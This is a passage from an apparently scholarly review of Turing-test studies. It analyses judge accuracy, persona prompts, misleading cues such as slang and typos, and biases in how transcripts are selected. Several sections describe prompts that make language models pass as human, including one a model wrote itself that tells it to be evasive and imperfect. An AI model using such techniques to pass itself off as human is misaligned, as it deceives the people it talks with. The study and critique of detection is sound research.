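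They chose the model by asking two questions, "Are you a bot?" and "Are you a man or a woman?", and then holding a trial conversation of ten exchanges. This checks whether a chatbot will stay in character, not whether anybody believes it. Jones and Bergen had chosen their persona because it did well with judges, and it raised the models' success rates by 18 to 37 percentage points in the five-minute games. The judges in the WhatsApp games said they recognised ChatGPT-4 because it answered more intelligently than the person did, which is the kind of giveaway that a persona prompt is written to prevent.

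GPT-4 Turbo is also older than GPT-5, but its age probably explains less. GPT-4 did have a persona in the single-partner experiment, and judges' sensitivity there corresponded to only about 60% accuracy in a forced choice. A model of the same family can evidently be quite hard to detect when it has better instructions.

Differences between the judges may explain some of the remaining difference in accuracy. Students in San Diego were better at picking out the AI than Prolific workers, and the Canterbury judges had a similar advantage, since the machine's prompt named their university and city but gave no details about campus life. They had also practised, and they took part in a laboratory, where people probably concentrate more than they do on an online task.

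Given these results, the Canterbury score isn't so surprising. San Diego students caught GPT-4o without a persona 83% of the time after about four exchanges. At the pace of the 15-minute games, 12 minutes allows about nine exchanges, for which the square-root model predicts 93%, well inside the Canterbury interval. On this rough estimate, extra time raises judges' accuracy by ten points against a machine that was already easy to catch. It helps much less against a well-disguised one. Temtsin and colleagues say their result may generalise to other language models, but the 15-minute games with Llama and GPT-5 are strong evidence that it doesn't, at least for conversations of that length.

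Temtsin and colleagues recommend allowing about 23 minutes for each machine game to avoid cutting judges off, and at least 44 minutes if researchers also run the man-woman game. The 23 minutes would have covered 90% of the machine games in their own study. Both figures are meant to help researchers plan laboratory time, not to limit the judge.

### The Kurzweil-Kapor wager

Jones and Bergen suggest that future tests could last an hour or several hours. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor had already agreed on such a test when they bet on whether a computer would pass by the end of 2029. Kurzweil (2002) gives the rules in *A wager on the Turing test*.

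Three judges each interview one computer and three people by text message, for two hours per candidate. That makes eight hours of conversation for every judge and 24 hours in all. The judges must not know the human candidates, even by reputation, and all four candidates may invent their life stories. Each judge then labels every candidate human or machine and ranks the four from least to most human. The computer has to meet two conditions:

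- At least two of the three judges label it human.
- Its median rank is equal to or higher than that of at least two of the three people.

A three-member committee picks the judges and settles the details. Kurzweil and Kapor, or their nominees, hold two of the seats and together choose the third member. A session consists of at least three trials, but the published rules don't specify how many the computer must pass.

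At the pace of the 15-minute San Diego games, two hours would allow about 88 exchanges, the number in the bottom row of the table of models above. If new exchanges keep bringing new evidence, a machine that judges detect about 60% of the time after five minutes would almost certainly be caught within two hours, and the wager is a much harder test than any of the experiments so far. If they don't, the machine could still be nearly as hard to detect, and the wager is only slightly harder than those experiments.

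Long interviews give each judge more evidence, but the test's weakness is that it has too few judges. A trial takes 24 hours of interviews and produces only three judgements about the computer. If each judge independently had a 60% chance of recognising the computer, it would still meet the first condition in 35% of trials. A machine that judges called human 70% of the time, about as often as they do real people in single-partner tests, would fail to meet that condition in 22% of trials.

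The wager is still open. Long Now's *How Hard Should the Turing Test Be* mentioned the $20,000 stake in 2014, when the University of Reading announced that Eugene Goostman had passed. Five-minute chats fall far short of the agreed terms, as do 15-minute ones. Barnett (2020) posted a question about the bet on the forecasting site Metaculus, where forecasters give Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. The question closes on 31 December 2029.

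## How judges decide and where they go wrong

In a Finnish experiment with no time limit, games lasted 30 to 100 minutes, and judges still couldn't reliably pick out the AI. The extra time gave them little extra evidence, since the typical judge asked only five questions, about as many as San Diego judges asked in five minutes. The organisers also collected a reason for every judgement, and these can show what kinds of reasoning led judges to choose the wrong witness.

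### The Finnish test

Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, ran a three-party test in May 2026 with people from Tampere University's participant database. They expected judges to do better than in the American experiments because language models learn from much less Finnish than English, and everyday spoken Finnish differs markedly from the standard written language. In an earlier, similar game with human impostors instead of machines, even second-generation Finnish Somalis had found it hard to pass as majority Finns.

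Thirty-six people completed the test. Each was the judge in one game and the human witness in another, and switched between the two on the same screen. The judge sent each question to both witnesses and saw their two answers together. After each pair of answers, the judge picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence from 1 to 4 and gave a reason. After at least three questions, the judge could give a final verdict based on the whole exchange.

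ChatGPT 5.2 played the machine. Segersven and Henttonen described the experiment to the model and asked it to suggest a prompt. The resulting prompt described a Finnish student or working adult aged 18 to 35 who types quickly on a phone, uses everyday expressions and incomplete sentences, forgets details, and is sometimes evasive or sarcastic. They added only an instruction to match the length of the human witness's answer. They acknowledge that this may have helped the machine, because judges couldn't use length as a clue.

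After the San Diego tests, Ben Bergen doubted that models could work out what would make them seem human. That doubt now looks weaker, because ChatGPT 5.2 came up with a character much like the San Diego persona when asked. However, the model may have learned how to do this from published accounts of earlier tests.

### What 36 games can rule out

Segersven and Henttonen score the judges with an identification ratio:

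identification ratio = (correct − incorrect) / (correct + incorrect + undecided)

The ratio runs from −1, when every judgement is wrong, to 1, when every judgement is right, and guessing gives 0 on average. Judgements with the lowest confidence rating count as undecided but stay in the total, so they pull the ratio toward 0. Adding 1 to the ratio and halving the result gives an accuracy in which each undecided judgement counts as half right, so a ratio of 0.2 corresponds to 60%.

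In their final verdicts, 17 judges were right, 16 were wrong and 3 were undecided. Subtracting the wrong verdicts from the right ones and dividing by all 36 gives a ratio of 0.03, which corresponds to an accuracy of 51%. Segersven and Henttonen had registered in advance that the model would pass if the ratio did not differ significantly from 0, and they report that it passed.

With only 36 games, this test is very easy to pass. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from about −0.30 to 0.36, so the judges' accuracy could be anywhere from 35% to 68%. If their true accuracy were 65%, an experiment of this size would fail to distinguish it from chance about half the time. The experiment also didn't include ELIZA or another easily detected machine to show that these judges could detect anything.

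The judgements after each question are more informative. Of 178, 66 were right, 70 were wrong and 42 were undecided. The average ratio per judge was −0.03, with a 95% interval from about −0.21 to 0.15, or an accuracy of about 40% to 57%. Judges were therefore probably not picking out the machine 60% of the time from question to question. But nearly a quarter of the judgements count as undecided, which alone keeps the figure close to 50%. A judge would get no credit for hesitant guesses, even if they were usually right.

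### Cues that helped and a cue that misled

Segersven and Henttonen sorted the judgements by the main thing the judge went by. The accuracy column again counts undecided judgements as half right.

| What the judge went by | Judgements | Identification ratio | Equivalent accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language style, such as slang, grammar or typos | 58 | −0.35 | 33% |
| Personal history, such as memories, feelings and tastes | 73 | 0.14 | 57% |
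| Technical probing of what language models can and can't do | 24 | 0.29 | 65% |
| Access to the physical world | 14 | 0.00 | 50% |
| Consistency with earlier answers | 9 | −0.11 | 44% |

The strongest result is that judgements based on language style were significantly less accurate than the rest (p < 0.001). The evidence that personal history helped is weak (p = 0.043), and the evidence that technical probing helped is weaker still (p = 0.059), although one of the paper's tables lists that result as significant. The categories are also rough, since the two researchers initially disagreed about 69 of the 178 judgements and settled them by discussion.

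The overall ratio is close to 0 because errors in one category cancelled successes in others. Judgements based on language style included 20 more wrong answers than right ones, while all the others together included 16 more right than wrong.

Judges had some reason to trust language. It was consistently the most accurate cue in earlier games where people imitated members of another group, because human outsiders slip up on local ways of talking. Half of the Finnish judges used language for their first judgement, and 30 of the 36 used it at least once. Personal history worked better than language, but judges who used it were less confident in their final verdicts than judges who never did.

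### The colloquial Finnish example

One judge asked what advice the witnesses would give their 10-year-old selves. The first witness said not to stress so much about what others think, to remember that things don't always work out straight away, and to keep doing the things you like even if they're a bit embarrassing. The second recommended starting to exercise earlier, not rushing to choose a career, and buying Bitcoin on turning 18.

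The judge chose the first witness as the human because of a missing comma and the spoken form "mee", which Segersven and Henttonen translate as "gonna". They present this as an example of the cue that misled judges, so the first witness was evidently the machine. They point out that the second answer was more specific and concrete. The judge had asked a good personal question but then ignored the content of the answers and went by spelling and punctuation.

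Sixteen judges cited colloquial language in 23 judgements, always as a sign of a human. They were right twice, wrong 15 times and undecided 6 times, which gives an identification ratio of −0.57.

If the machine and the people had written alike, judges who went by slang should have been right about half the time. Guessing would produce a split as lopsided as 15 to 2 only about once in 400 experiments. The real odds are somewhat less extreme because some judges appear more than once and because Segersven and Henttonen looked at this cue after seeing the results. Still, the most natural explanation is that the witnesses differed visibly and judges interpreted the difference backwards. Someone who assumed that the more colloquial answer came from the machine would have been right in 15 of those 17 cases. Excluding all 23 judgements leaves 64 right and 55 wrong.

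The difference probably came from the prompt, which asked for everyday expressions and imperfect sentences. The human witnesses had no such instruction, and some may have written more carefully than usual because they were in a university study. Judges therefore can't just reverse their rule, because the new one would fail if someone asked the model for tidier Finnish.

### Typos as proof of humanity

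In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian (of Google DeepMind) and Palminteri (2026) found a similar trust in untidy writing. They collected yes-or-no answers to 60 moral dilemmas and everyday choices, each with a short justification, from 30 people and two early OpenAI GPT-3.5 models. New participants then judged whether a person or an AI had written each answer, and earned a small bonus for each correct judgment. They were right 64% of the time when the AI answers came from the older model and 71% when they came from the newer one.

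These models rarely made typos, so participants who took a typo as a sign of a human writer were using a good clue. Garcia and colleagues then had GPT-3.5 shorten the older model's answers and add typos until they matched the human answers in both respects. A new group of 77 participants still tended to label answers with typos as human, although typos no longer distinguished the two sources. Detection accuracy fell but stayed above chance. The human answers still used the first person more often than the model's did, which was one clue the rewriting had left in place.

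The models are too old for the 64% and 71% to show much about how detectable current models are. Judges' habit of treating typos as a sign of a human should matter more with newer models, which can produce typos on request.

### Outdated ideas about how AI writes

A few years earlier, people had instead taken mistakes as a sign of AI. *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed* (2022) describes experiments with short self-presentations, in which readers were 5% more likely to label a text as AI-generated if it had grammatical problems, even though such texts were 15% less likely to come from an AI. Readers evidently still expected AI to struggle with grammar. By 2026 the Finnish judges expected it to write too correctly, and a prompt that the model itself had written was enough to make that expectation wrong too.

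Expectations about style can mislead people even without a persona. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers pairs of passages of about 100 words. One passage came from a published text or other human source, and the other was GPT-4o's continuation of the same text. Participants chose which passage was easier to read and which one they thought a person had written.

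Many participants assumed that AI writing would be hard to read, which misled them when GPT-4o wrote the more readable passage. Among participants who got no feedback, the odds of a correct answer were nearly eight times as high when they found the human passage more readable. They also did better when GPT-4o's continuation was more static than the original, which fits an expectation that machines write stiffly. Several participants were consistently wrong, and Milička and colleagues suspect that they had stuck to a bad strategy.

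Participants who received no feedback were less accurate the more confident they felt, and at the top of the seven-point confidence scale they were wrong more than half the time. Researchers who discard unconfident judgements to remove guesses could therefore end up with a less accurate set.

### Rudeness, ignorance and answers that seem too good

The San Diego judges who mistook ELIZA for a person because it was rude relied on another common belief, that machines are polite and well informed. Judges who took ignorance as a sign of a human relied on the same belief, though they were often right.

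Judges can identify a machine because its answers seem too good. In *Attributions toward Artificial Agents in a modified Moral Turing Test* (Aharoni and Fernandes, 2024), American adults rated moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4 without knowing the source. They rated GPT-4's as better on almost every dimension, including virtuousness and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the source, they did better than chance, possibly because they assumed the better evaluations were the machine's.

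A prompt can exploit this belief to mislead the judge. For the Finnish test, ChatGPT 5.2 wrote a prompt that instructed the model to appear credible as an ordinary person rather than intelligent or helpful. The prompt allowed the model to be unsure and to dodge questions, which also makes revealing mistakes easier to avoid.

### Seeing a mind in a simple program

The ELIZA effect probably influences three-party results less than its fame suggests, because a judge who readily credits any partner with a mind will do so for both witnesses. Even in Jones and Bergen's single-partner GPT-4 experiment, where the effect could have helped the ELIZA program, judges called it human much less often than they did real people.

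With fluent models, a broader tendency to assume that a partner is human matters more. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* reports on groups of three, with zero, one or two AI members, that worked on a task such as creative writing or a survival exercise. Afterwards, participants said whether each of the others was human. Excluding "not sure" answers, they called the AI members human in 358 of 575 judgements (62%) and the real people human in 495 of 740 (67%). Most participants seem to have assumed the others were human unless they had a reason to doubt it, and the AI members seldom gave them one.

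### Mistaking real people for machines

The same participants called a real person an AI in 245 of 887 judgements, or 28%, and weren't sure in another 147. Listeners made the same mistake in the speech test described in *Human or Machine?*, judging real people to be machines about 13% of the time in English and 30% in Chinese.

Written articles can produce even more false alarms. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired freelancers to read nonfiction articles and label each as human-written or AI-generated. Four readers who rarely or never used language models for writing labelled 52% of the human-written articles as AI-generated. They tended to attribute any neutral tone to AI, and they also took unusual or "fancy" words as a sign of it.

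This bias doesn't show in a three-party score, because a judge who picks the machine as the human also rejects the real person. The judge may have found the machine convincing, or may have found the person suspicious and picked the machine by default. Researchers could separate these two reasons by asking judges to rate each witness before choosing.

Outside experiments, mistaking a human for an AI harms different people than mistaking an AI for a human. Milička and colleagues give the example of an overconfident teacher who accuses a student of cheating. If the student wrote the essay, the accusation harms them however accurate the teacher is overall.

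### Disagreement and the belief that a machine is speaking

Garcia and colleagues also asked participants whether they agreed with each answer and its justification. Participants agreed less often with answers they believed an AI had written, regardless of who actually had. This held for everyday choices and both kinds of moral dilemma when averaged over the two original sets of answers.

But in the most difficult dilemmas, such as whether to push someone off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley, participants agreed more with the models' answers than with the human ones. They apparently liked the machine's reasoning and attributed it to people. Garcia and colleagues explain this as favouritism toward one's own group, in this case humans. They think moral questions may strengthen this favouritism, because many people don't regard an AI as a moral agent.

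Another explanation is that participants guessed AI because they disliked a justification. Nobody told them who had written an answer, so "believed to be AI" means only that they guessed AI. To test whether belief changes agreement, researchers would have to randomly label the same answers "human" or "AI".

If disagreement leads people to suspect a machine, it could also distort a Turing-style test. A witness who shared the judge's opinions would seem more human, whether or not it was, and this could help chatbots because they tend to be agreeable. The study didn't involve conversation, so this is a guess.

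### Does using chatbots help?

Frequent chatbot use doesn't seem to help judges much. In San Diego it didn't predict accuracy at either game length. Zhao and colleagues found that neither sensitivity nor response bias varied with how much participants said they used chatbots, and Milička and colleagues found that how often participants worked with AI had no effect.

The speech test is an exception. Listeners most familiar with AI were right 78.8% of the time, compared with 64.2% for those least familiar. The paper concludes that experience matters more than demographics, and that the test may become harder for machines to pass as the public gets used to them. But younger listeners also did better than older ones, so age may explain part of the apparent effect of familiarity. Recordings with synthetic voices outnumbered recordings of people alone, so listeners could also have gained a few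 points simply by answering "machine" more often.

How judges use language models may matter more than how much they use them. In Russell and colleagues' first experiment, the four readers with little experience of writing with AI caught 57% of the AI-generated articles but also wrongly flagged 52% of the human-written ones. Five others, who often used language models for writing or editing, caught 93% and wrongly flagged only 4%. The majority vote of these five was wrong on one of 300 articles, some of which a model had written specifically to seem human.

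Russell and colleagues tested only nine readers, but luck is unlikely to explain the experts' accuracy, given how they were found. One of the first five readers did almost perfectly, and that person edited AI-generated text every day. The researchers then recruited four more people with similar backgrounds, and all four did about as well. People who edit AI text know where it came from, so they get a kind of practice that casual chatbot use doesn't provide.

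Even an expert can rely too much on one cue. One of the five experts caught at least 26 of the 30 AI articles in each of the first three batches. But this reader treated informality as a sign of human writing, and later caught only 5 of 30 articles by OpenAI's o1-pro and none of the 30 that o1-pro wrote to sound more human. The other four experts still caught most of these articles, which is a good reason to use several judges who rely on different cues.

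Familiarity with style appears to matter more than knowledge of the subject. *Detecting Artificial Intelligence–Generated Versus Human-Written Medical Student Essays* found that both medical and humanities experts could identify ChatGPT's essays, mainly by their language and style.

It is unclear how much of this skill would carry over to conversation. Articles of several hundred words have room for the vocabulary and formulaic conclusions that experts look for, but a witness in San Diego typically sent about four short messages. A persona prompt also removes much of the usual AI style. Jones and Bergen leave tests with expert judges to future work.

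### Practice, feedback and hints

Milička and colleagues randomly chose some participants to learn after each pair whether they had been right. This group averaged 65.1% correct, against 55.4% for those who got their results only at the end. With feedback, each additional pair raised the odds of a correct answer by about 5%, while the other group didn't improve. Nobody told participants what to look for. Feedback mostly seems to have helped people abandon bad rules, since those who got it relied much less on readability and none of them was consistently wrong. The worst overconfidence also disappeared in this group.

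A short written hint can also work. Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Muttreja and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Spot the Virtual Patient (VP)?*, gave 50 psychology students 20 pieces of dialogue between a doctor and a patient. A doctor in training played the patient in ten of them, and GPT-4o answered the same questions in the other ten. Half the students first read that computers tend to write more formally, avoid "um" and "ah", repeat fewer words and sometimes give longer answers.

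| Students | Human dialogues recognised | AI dialogues recognised | Overall accuracy | d' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hint | 78% | 32% | 55% | 0.3 |
| With the hint | 85% | 52% | 68% | 1.1 |

The d' values, calculated from the average percentages, suggest that the hint made students better at telling the sources apart, not just readier to answer "AI". Without the hint, they had called most of the AI dialogues human, and the paper presents this as a sign of realism. But the AI dialogues still differed from the human ones in ways that people could notice if they knew where to look.

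Hosseinpourkhoshkbari and colleagues based the hint on an analysis of dialogues from the same project, so it fitted the test unusually well. It could mislead judges in other tests. The Finnish judges who took colloquial language as a sign of a human were following much the same advice, and it led them to mistake the machine for a person. Training in specific cues works only as far as the machines people meet later resemble the ones they trained on. Feedback from the actual opponent is safer, but few people get any in ordinary life.

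The closest thing to a live test of whether practice helps is a group-chat game. In *Detecting AI Impostors*, Schumacher, Rajarajan and colleagues (2026) had teams of three to five middle-school students chat under code names with an equal number of bots. Each bot impersonated one of the students, using their hobbies and copying their writing style. After every 100 seconds of chat, the students voted on whom to eliminate, and at the end they saw which participants were bots.

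The students became more accurate as they played, even though the bots received more personal information on the second day. They gradually moved from judging how messages were written to testing what classmates would know about each other and their surroundings. This is encouraging, because judging by style failed in Finland and the bots in this game were designed to copy style. But every player saw the answers and got to know the game and the group better, so the improvement can't be credited solely to practice at spotting AI. Strangers in a standard Turing-style test also have far less shared knowledge to draw on.

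A contribution to the *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) proposes looking for talented judges rather than training ordinary ones. A first phase would find the people who are best at judging, and in a second phase only they would judge the machines. This departs from Turing's wish for jurors who weren't experts on machines, but it would be a better test of whether anyone can tell machines from humans.

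It is still unclear whether some judges are reliably good at spotting AI in short conversations. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* reports that performance was uniformly poor, with no reliable minority of skilled judges. However, its 786 participants made only two judgements each, which is too few to show who is skilled. Identifying skilled judges would require many more games per person, and new games to confirm the result.

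## Judging finished transcripts, and who selects them

Someone who reads a finished conversation can't ask follow-up questions and may not know what a good answer would look like. A San Diego student who asks where to get lunch on campus can check the reply against memory, but a stranger who reads it later can't tell whether the suggested café exists. Most transcripts also leave out how long each reply took.

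Judging finished transcripts also has some advantages. Readers can go back over a conversation without having to keep it going, and researchers can show the same text to many people to find out which conversations mislead nearly everyone. A live test can't show this because each conversation has only one judge. Reading is also closer to ordinary life online, where many more people read a public exchange than take part in it.

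### The same conversations, live and on paper

Rathi, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *GPT-4 is judged more human than humans*, compared judges who read finished conversations with judges who had asked the questions themselves. They gave 500 conversations from the public online test of 2023 to 109 students at UC San Diego, who each read 50 and labelled the witness human or AI. The students knew that the questioner was always human. Half of the witnesses were people and the rest were ELIZA, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The scores are out of date for current AI systems, but the comparison between readers and live judges is still useful.

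The live judges had been right in 64.8% of these conversations, and the readers were right in 48.6%. Readers identified ELIZA as an AI in 85% of cases, but they judged the most successful version of GPT-4 to be human 78% of the time. They judged real people to be human only 58% of the time, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about −0.6. First-time live judges in the public test had been slightly better than chance at telling GPT-4 from people, with a d' of about 0.3.

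Being unable to ask questions probably accounts for part of the 16-percentage-point drop, but we can't tell how much from this design. Rathi and colleagues warn that the two groups of judges came from different populations, since the live judges had arrived through social media. The live judges had also learned after each game whether they were right, while the readers got no feedback. Carelessness among the readers can't be the whole explanation, because they did well against ELIZA. A better experiment would recruit one group of people, randomly assign half to talk with the witnesses, and have the other half read the resulting conversations.

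Readers and live judges gave the same verdict on a conversation only 55% of the time, hardly more than chance, so they were evidently reacting to different evidence. The readers improved slightly as they went along (p = 0.041), even without feedback. Many said they began by checking grammar and formality but later came to suspect witnesses who used too much slang. The Finnish judges, by contrast, kept treating slang as a sign of a human.

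Unlike the conversations people come across online, these transcripts contain questions from judges who were trying to expose a machine, and some of those questions probably helped the readers. Someone scrolling through a discussion also has no reason to think that half of the speakers are machines. People could therefore be even worse at detecting AI in ordinary reading than the readers who scored 48.6% here.

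### Many readers, few conversations

Although the students made about 5,450 judgements in all, the reported percentages for the most successful GPT-4 version are consistent with a sample of just 55 transcripts, each read by about 11 students. If a few of those transcripts happened to be unusually convincing, all their readers would have been fooled together.

Adding readers can't fix this. By the formula for repeated decisions, *n* conversations are never worth more than *n*/ρ independent decisions, however many people read each one, where ρ is the correlation between two readers' results on the same conversation. If ρ is 0.2, 55 conversations with 11 readers each are worth about 200 independent decisions, and a million readers each would raise that only to 275. Researchers who want a more precise figure for a machine need more conversations with it.

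Extra readers are more useful for judging a single text. If 11 readers are each right 60% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote among them will be right about 75% of the time. Voting helped the five experts who judged articles in Russell and colleagues' experiment. But voting lowers accuracy when most readers are wrong. If 11 readers are each right 22% of the time, the rate against GPT-4 here, the majority would be right only about 2% of the time.

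### Listening to recorded conversations

A judge who hears a recording is in much the same position as one who reads a transcript. In the speech test in *Human or Machine?*, 397 people made 2,968 judgements of recordings lasting 20 to 60 seconds. Speaker A opens the conversation, Speaker B responds, and the listener decides whether Speaker B is a human or a machine.

The researchers used three kinds of dialogue. In the first, two people talked to each other. In the second, a person talked to one of nine speech-to-speech systems, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the third, which the researchers called "pseudo-human", text-to-speech software read both parts of a written script, and the researchers added short pauses and background noise. Some of the scripts were lightly edited versions of real conversations, and GPT-4o wrote the others.

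The last two columns of this table are calculated from the accuracy figures, using the 70% recognition rate for real people.

| What listeners heard | Listeners right | d' | Equivalent forced-choice accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 70% | – | – |
| A person and a speech system | 84% | 1.5 | 86% |
| A script read by synthetic voices | 64% | 0.9 | 73% |
| All recordings | 73% | – | – |

The overall accuracy of 73% is only six points above the 67% a listener would have scored by always answering "machine", since Speaker B was synthetic in about two thirds of the judgements. The d' values are clearer evidence that listeners could tell the speech systems from people fairly easily.

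Listeners mistook the synthetic scripts for people 36% of the time and the speech systems 16% of the time. The researchers infer that the speech systems had problems beyond the sound of their voices. This is reasonable, but the comparison favours the scripts because no machine had to generate a reply during those recordings, and some used words that originally came from people.

Listeners recognised real people more often in English (87%) than in Chinese (70%). The combined figure was 70.3%, so English recordings must have supplied only about 2% of the judgements about real people, perhaps 15 in all. The Chinese figure is therefore far more reliable.

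### Which speaker is the AI?

When a judge reads a conversation between a person and a machine and must identify the AI, the speakers' roles can give the answer away. If the person always asks for help and the machine always provides it, a judge who always picks the helper will score 100% without noticing anything about how either one writes. If the machine instead plays a customer and a real employee helps it, that judge will score 0%. Neither score is good evidence of whether the machine's language resembles a person's.

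Machines can also fall back into the helper's role without anyone assigning it to them. In early trial recordings for *Human or Machine?*, the speech systems often mentioned that they were assistants, or behaved like generic assistants when they were supposed to be somebody else. The researchers tried three ways of preventing this:

- The human speaker opened with an opinion, such as not understanding why people shower in the morning.
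- The system received a role, such as a mother hearing that her child had scored 60 in a maths exam.
- The system received a role along with an instruction to sound more humanlike.

Even so, the people who later rated the recordings found many of the systems too formal and too quick to agree, thank and apologise. One system, for example, responded to a plan to spend five days in Korea by calling it amazing and a "fantastic choice". This manner is easiest to notice beside a person who doesn't share it, though a judge might recognise it anywhere.

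Simulated patients and clients raise the same difficulty. A patient mostly answers questions and a doctor mostly asks them, so a reader who knows which part the machine plays can identify it by its role alone. Without that knowledge, a reader may rely on the stereotype that AI gives the advice and choose the doctor. The virtual-patient experiment with psychology students avoided this by giving the person and GPT-4o the same role.

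When readers have to pick out the AI in a dialogue, researchers can have the person and the machine play the helper equally often and speak first equally often. A judge who always picks the helper, or always picks the first speaker, will then score 50%.

The usual formula for converting forced-choice accuracy into sensitivity may also fail here. It assumes that the judge's impressions of the two witnesses vary independently, which is more plausible for two separate chats than for two people discussing the same thing. A dull topic, for example, can make both speakers seem mechanical. If the two impressions have a correlation of *r*, the formula becomes

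z(accuracy) = d' / √(2(1 − *r*))

With a d' of 0.77, accuracy rises from 71% when *r* is 0 to 78% when *r* is 0.5, because whatever affects both speakers equally cancels out in the comparison. The conversation can also make detection harder if either speaker starts to copy the other's style. Scores from this layout are therefore not directly comparable with scores from tests that use two separate conversations.

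### Showing only the best conversations

Transcript tests also let researchers choose what judges see, and even mild selection can have a large effect on accuracy. Suppose judges can pick out a machine 73% of the time in a forced choice (a d' of 0.85). Someone with the same taste as the judges reads two of the machine's conversations at a time and shows the judges whichever seems more human, while the human conversations are a random sample. Under the usual bell-curve assumptions, accuracy falls to about 59%. If the selector instead picks the most human-seeming of three, accuracy falls to about 50%.

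In this example, the machine's typical conversations are as easy to detect as before, but judges never see them. The result would still support the claim that the machine sometimes produces conversations that pass for human, though not a claim about what happens when someone starts a new chat with it. The first claim may be all that matters to a fraudster who can discard failures.

Selecting transcripts by the live judges' verdicts is harder to spot. Rathi and colleagues chose equal numbers of conversations in which live judges had called the best version of GPT-4 human and in which they had called it an AI, so the live judges' score of about 50% on those transcripts resulted from the sampling. This causes little distortion here because the pass rate in the full public test was also about 50%. If the live judges had caught GPT-4 in 80% of its games, the same procedure would have hidden most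 of their success.

### Dropping short or broken games

Rathi and colleagues found that their readers were less accurate on longer transcripts. They suggest this is because judges could stop early, so the short conversations may have been the easy ones. If so, leaving out very short conversations, as researchers often do because they contain little to judge, would have lowered the readers' accuracy.

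The San Diego games show that the effect can also go in the opposite direction. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) turned the five-minute games into paired transcripts for testing machine judges, some of which were much more accurate than the original human judges. It included only dialogues above a minimum length, which left 557 pairs. The counts below for those pairs are calculated from the paper's percentages for the live judges. Subtracting them from the full results gives the counts for the dropped games, assuming that all 557 pairs were among the 1,023 games that Jones and Bergen analysed.

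| Machine's prompt | Judges right, games kept | Judges right, games dropped | Judges right, all games |
|---|---|---|---|
| With persona | 108 of 271 (40%) | 69 of 230 (30%) | 177 of 501 (35%) |
| No persona (including ELIZA) | 196 of 286 (69%) | 171 of 236 (72%) | 367 of 522 (70%) |
| All machines | 304 of 557 (55%) | 240 of 466 (52%) | 544 of 1,023 (53%) |

Dropping nearly half of the games barely changed the overall score. But against machines with the persona, judges did noticeably worse in the dropped games than in the kept ones (p ≈ 0.02), perhaps because the persona makes a good first impression that weakens as the chat goes on. Against the other machines, judges did slightly better in the dropped games, but that difference could easily be chance. A length limit can therefore make one machine look easier to detect and another harder while barely changing the average.

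*Human or Machine?* removed recordings in which a system revealed that it was an AI, answered in the wrong language or became openly aggressive. This makes sense if the aim is to study voices, because listeners don't need to judge the voice of a machine that introduces itself as an assistant. But if a system reveals itself in 20% of its conversations, and listeners catch it in 84% of the rest, its true detection rate is about 87%. Researchers should count such failures when they claim that a system can hold a conversation without anyone noticing that it is an AI.

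### Making the people more like the machines

Selection can also affect the human side of the comparison. Friends interrupt each other, and many speech systems can't yet do this naturally. *Human or Machine?* therefore removed many human conversations with interruptions, and kept only those in which each person contributed about half the utterances. It also evened out the pauses and volume in all the recordings, and matched the topics.

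Some of this is good practice. Long pauses caused by a slow internet connection, or quiet speech caused by a badly placed microphone, don't show how humanlike a system is. Matching topics stops listeners from learning that conversations about banking, say, are always artificial. But interruptions are part of how people talk, and with them removed, the test measures only whether a system converses like an unusually orderly person.

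The changes probably made the test easier for the machines, which makes their failure more convincing. If listeners had scored 50%, the same changes would have been a serious weakness, because nobody could have known whether the systems had caught up or the researchers had removed the remaining differences.

The human speakers in a test can be unrepresentative even without any filtering. IEMOCAP, one of the speech collections that supplied human conversations for the project, consists of performances by actors. An actor playing an emotional scene may sound less natural than someone chatting with a friend, and a listener who calls the actor a machine may be reacting to the performance. Rathi and colleagues removed transcripts with abusive, racist or disturbing language to protect their readers. This may have removed some transcripts that were easy to judge, since players of "Human or Not?"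 found rude people especially easy to recognise as human.

Whether it is fair to match human and machine replies depends on what the study claims to show. Matching their length helps show whether their content differs. But a study of whether people would notice a chatbot in a real discussion should not match lengths, because a chatbot that always writes three paragraphs will do so there too.

### How pooling produced 53%

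Researchers can change the overall accuracy without removing any conversations, by changing how often each machine appears. Overall accuracy is the average of judges' accuracy against each machine, weighted by that machine's share of the games. The 53% for the five-minute San Diego games averages results ranging from 27% to 78%, so leaving out some of the machines changes it a lot.

| San Diego games included | Judges right | Accuracy |
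|---|---|---|
| All six machines | 544 of 1,023 | 53% |
| Only the two machines with the persona | 177 of 501 | 35% |
| Only the four machines without it | 367 of 522 | 70% |
| All except GPT-4.5 with the persona | 475 of 769 | 62% |
| All except ELIZA and GPT-4o | 344 of 765 | 45% |

The judges and machines are the same across these rows. The two persona machines appeared in about half of the games because Jones and Bergen assigned them two of each judge's four games. If all six machines had appeared equally often and judges' accuracy against each had stayed the same, overall accuracy would have been about 59%.

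A large sample makes the pooled figure of 53% more precise but no more meaningful, because it combines very different results. Judges were right about three quarters of the time against ELIZA and GPT-4o, and wrong about three quarters of the time against GPT-4.5 with the persona. The pooled figure's 90% confidence interval runs from about 51% to 56%, so it would easily pass an equivalence test with a margin of 10 percentage points, and someone could then claim that judges' accuracy is practically the same as chance. If 55% of the games in a test used that version of GPT-4.5 and 45% used GPT-4o, judges' average accuracy would be almost exactly 50%, even though their accuracy against each model would be far from 50%.

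The same problem affects the 54.6% human score that Hager and colleagues list beside the machine judges' scores. The live judges were right 69% of the time when the machine had no persona and 40% of the time when it had one, but the single score makes it look as if they were nearly guessing.

Mixing groups of judges has a smaller effect in San Diego. Giving the more accurate students the same weight as the Prolific workers would raise overall accuracy only from 53% to 54%. With nine Prolific workers for every student, it would be about 49%.

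### What to report about the sample

To interpret an accuracy figure, a reader needs to know how the conversations reached the judges. A study should report:

- how many conversations the researchers collected from each machine and from people, and how many they removed at each stage, with the reasons;
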